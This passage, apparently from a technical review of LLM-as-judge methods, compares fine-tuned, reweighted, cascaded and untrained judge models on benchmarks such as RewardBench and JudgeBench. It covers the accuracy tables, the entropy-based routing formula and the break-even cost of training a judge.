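|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Rubric with six criteria in the prompt | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuning, all 35,156 labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% |

With 256 labels per source, fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of the two larger Qwen models. A written rubric did better than fine-tuning on all three Qwen models, but it also relied on labels, because Cao and colleagues used the full training set to choose its six criteria.

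Reweighting leaves the model unchanged. The judge compares the two answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and a simple formula learns how much each quality should count:

P(first answer is better) = σ(b + Σₖ wₖdₖ)

Here dₖ is the judge's verdict on quality k, wₖ is its learned weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. When the criteria change, the company only has to refit the weights. However, asking about 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 calls per pair. A version with six qualities needs only 12, and with all the labels it came within 1.1 points of the full version on each Qwen model.

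Mukherjee and Sitaram also got better results from a classifier trained on the internal activity of an unchanged 24B judge than from full fine-tuning of that judge with the same 3,349 human labels. Fine-tuning also caused a drop on safety, but they used a standard training recipe without adjusting its settings, and better settings might have avoided the drop.

A fine-tuned judge can still apply new rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Perplexity's Decider, an open fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B that reads new written criteria but returns only probabilities. They compared it with three of the cheaper commercial models on nine sets of human judgments. The Decider was significantly more accurate in 8 of the 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 5. The commercial models cost 18 to 357 times as much. One of the nine sets comes from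 HelpSteer2, whose labels were also in the Decider's training data, which may have helped it there. Because it returns only probabilities, the Decider could handle the company's April review but not the critiques in May.

### Critiques that another model has to use

*CompassJudger-2* tests whether judges' critiques are useful. Three chat models answered the questions in AlignBench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge critiqued each answer, and the chat model then revised its answer. The table shows average scores on a 100-point scale.

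| Model revising its answers | Original answers | After RISE-Judge-7B's critiques | After CompassJudger-2-7B's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.35 | 35.52 | 38.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.34 | 48.16 | 52.30 |
| InternLM3-8B | 58.57 | 56.92 | 59.54 |

RISE-Judge's critiques lowered the average for two of the three models, while CompassJudger-2's raised it for all three. The two judges are less than 3 points apart on RewardBench, so a user who compared only how well they pick winners would not have expected this difference. RISE-Judge's weak instruction following may be part of the reason, since a critic that overlooks a constraint can lead another model to break it.

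The test doesn't show that judge training caused the bad critiques. Showing that would require critiques from the parent models, or at least a round in which the chat models revised without any critique. CompassJudger-2 was trained on Arena-Hard's judging template, so its advice may have suited that benchmark especially well, but its critiques also raised the AlpacaEval and AlignBench scores.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

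A narrow judge can still save money if it handles only the cases it is good at. Huang and colleagues proposed CascadedEval to make up for the limits they had found in fine-tuned judges. The small judge grades every case, and GPT-4 then grades the half on which the small judge was less certain.

They measure certainty by entropy, which is low when the judge puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it over many. For an output y of T tokens,

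H_θ(y | x) = − (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p_θ(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log p_θ(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. They then subtract the parent's entropy on the same output:

U = H_judge − H_parent

The subtraction is meant to isolate the confidence that came from judge training. A low U means that the judge is much surer than its parent was, which suggests that the case resembles the training data. (Some of the paper's captions treat higher scores as more confident, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

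Suppose a verdict is a single token with two possible values, and four cases come in.

| Case | Judge's probability for its verdict | Judge's entropy | Parent's probability for that verdict | Parent's entropy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

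Using the judge's entropy alone would send cases 3 and 4 to GPT-4. The correction sends cases 2 and 4 instead. The judge is confident about case 2, but the model it was fine-tuned from was even more confident, so fine-tuning added no confidence.

On four test sets, CascadedEval raised JudgeLM-7B's average from 69.68 to 77.51 and Auto-J's from 69.08 to 77.22. GPT-4 alone averaged 78.92, at twice the API cost. Part of the gain comes from using GPT-4 for half the cases. Sending it a random half would bring JudgeLM to about 74.3, so choosing the cases by entropy added about 3 points. The correction for the parent contributed little. When Huang and colleagues compared ways of finding the half of the cases the judge was most likely to get right, corrected and plain entropy differed by less than 0.7 points on average for both judges, and plain entropy was slightly ahead for JudgeLM.

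The method can't catch errors that the judge makes confidently. If a new rubric reversed the judge's usual preference and the judge ignored it, its entropy could stay low while its verdicts were wrong. The company that changes its criteria every month would run this risk each time.

Li and colleagues tested a similar cascade with current models. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and any pair on which its average confidence was below 0.9 went to GPT-6 Astra. They had set that threshold using 96 other pairs. The cascade sent 31% of the 1,610 test pairs to GPT-6 Astra and judged 93.4% of all pairs correctly. GPT-6 Astra alone judged 92.5% correctly, and the cascade cost 41% as much. On the JudgeBench pairs alone, where Jev is weaker, 65% went to GPT-6 Astra and the saving shrank to a third.

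Confidence predicted whether a verdict was right less well when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, and it did not predict this at all for general responses with no reference text. An untrained Qwen3.5 27B was a less useful first stage than Jev because it was confident enough to settle only 55% of the RewardBench pairs and 20% of the JudgeBench pairs.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades mostly save money and add little accuracy. A larger model can correct a small judge only where the two make different mistakes, but when Jev was confidently wrong, the cheaper commercial models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

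### Untrained judges and frontier prices in 2026

The alternative to fine-tuning has also improved. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested open and commercial models, all of them general models except Skywork, which its developers trained to score answers.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Fee per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, run locally | 87.5% | 66.9% | 84.2% | none |
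| Qwen3.5 27B, run locally | 90.1% | 77.4% | 84.7% | none |
| Skywork V2 8B, run locally | 94.0% | 71.1% | not run | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 76.0% | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | $6.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | $12.18 |

An untrained 27B model now comes within 3 points of the frontier models on RewardBench but trails them by almost 16 on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct. The local Qwen models ran without reasoning, which probably widened that gap. They have no fee, but running them requires hardware. At these prices, 100,000 verdicts from GPT-6 Astra cost about $1,200. GPT-5.6 Sol costs half as much and is at least as accurate on all three tests.

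Agreement with human ratings is less impressive. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compared judge models with people on 390 judgments about encyclopedia articles. Qwen3-80B-A3B, run locally, matched the human judgment 72.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 83.6% of the time and cost 13 cents per article.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found much weaker agreement for two older and smaller models. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their average scores correlated at 0.275 with Llama 3 8B's scores and 0.340 with Qwen2.5-7B's. Each judge gave the same score in all three runs for over 92% of the answers, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that people would agree with it. Llama also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, so these results may not apply to the answers people grade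 today.

### Whether fine-tuning still pays

If the goal is to replace a commercial judge, the number of verdicts needed to recover the cost of training is

N = F / (c_large − c_small)

where F is the cost of training and the two c's are the costs per verdict. Take F as the $4,000 that Zhu and colleagues paid for JudgeLM's labels, and c_small as $0.30 per 1,000 verdicts, which is within Wang's range for an 8B model. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the training pays for itself after about 340,000 verdicts. Compared with Gemini 3 Flash, it takes about 19 million. These are rough figures, because prompt lengths differ and staff time isn't included. A company that changes its criteria every month would have to reach that number every month, and even a fixed rubric needs occasional retraining as the graded models improve.

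A fine-tuned judge costs no less per verdict than an open model of the same size without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough. It can when labels are plentiful. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, a 4B model fine-tuned on all 35,156 labels reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for a 27B model without fine-tuning. Someone with a stable, high-volume task could therefore use a judge about a seventh of the size.

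Geuter and colleagues report a large gain even when the starting model is strong. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 on their test of decisions, which combines accuracy with how well the stated probabilities match the results, and Jev scored 80.1. Fine-tuning on 261,561 examples raised Gemma's score to 89.0. About a quarter of the test questions came from the same program that wrote some of the training questions, so part of the gain is on questions similar to the training data. The test also covers many decisions besides grading, such as sending a request to the right team.

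Training a small judge is harder to justify when the answers are hard to check. In Li and colleagues' results, Skywork scores 1.5 points above GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench, but on JudgeBench it scores 22 points below GPT-6 Astra and 6 below Qwen3.5 27B, which had no training as a judge.
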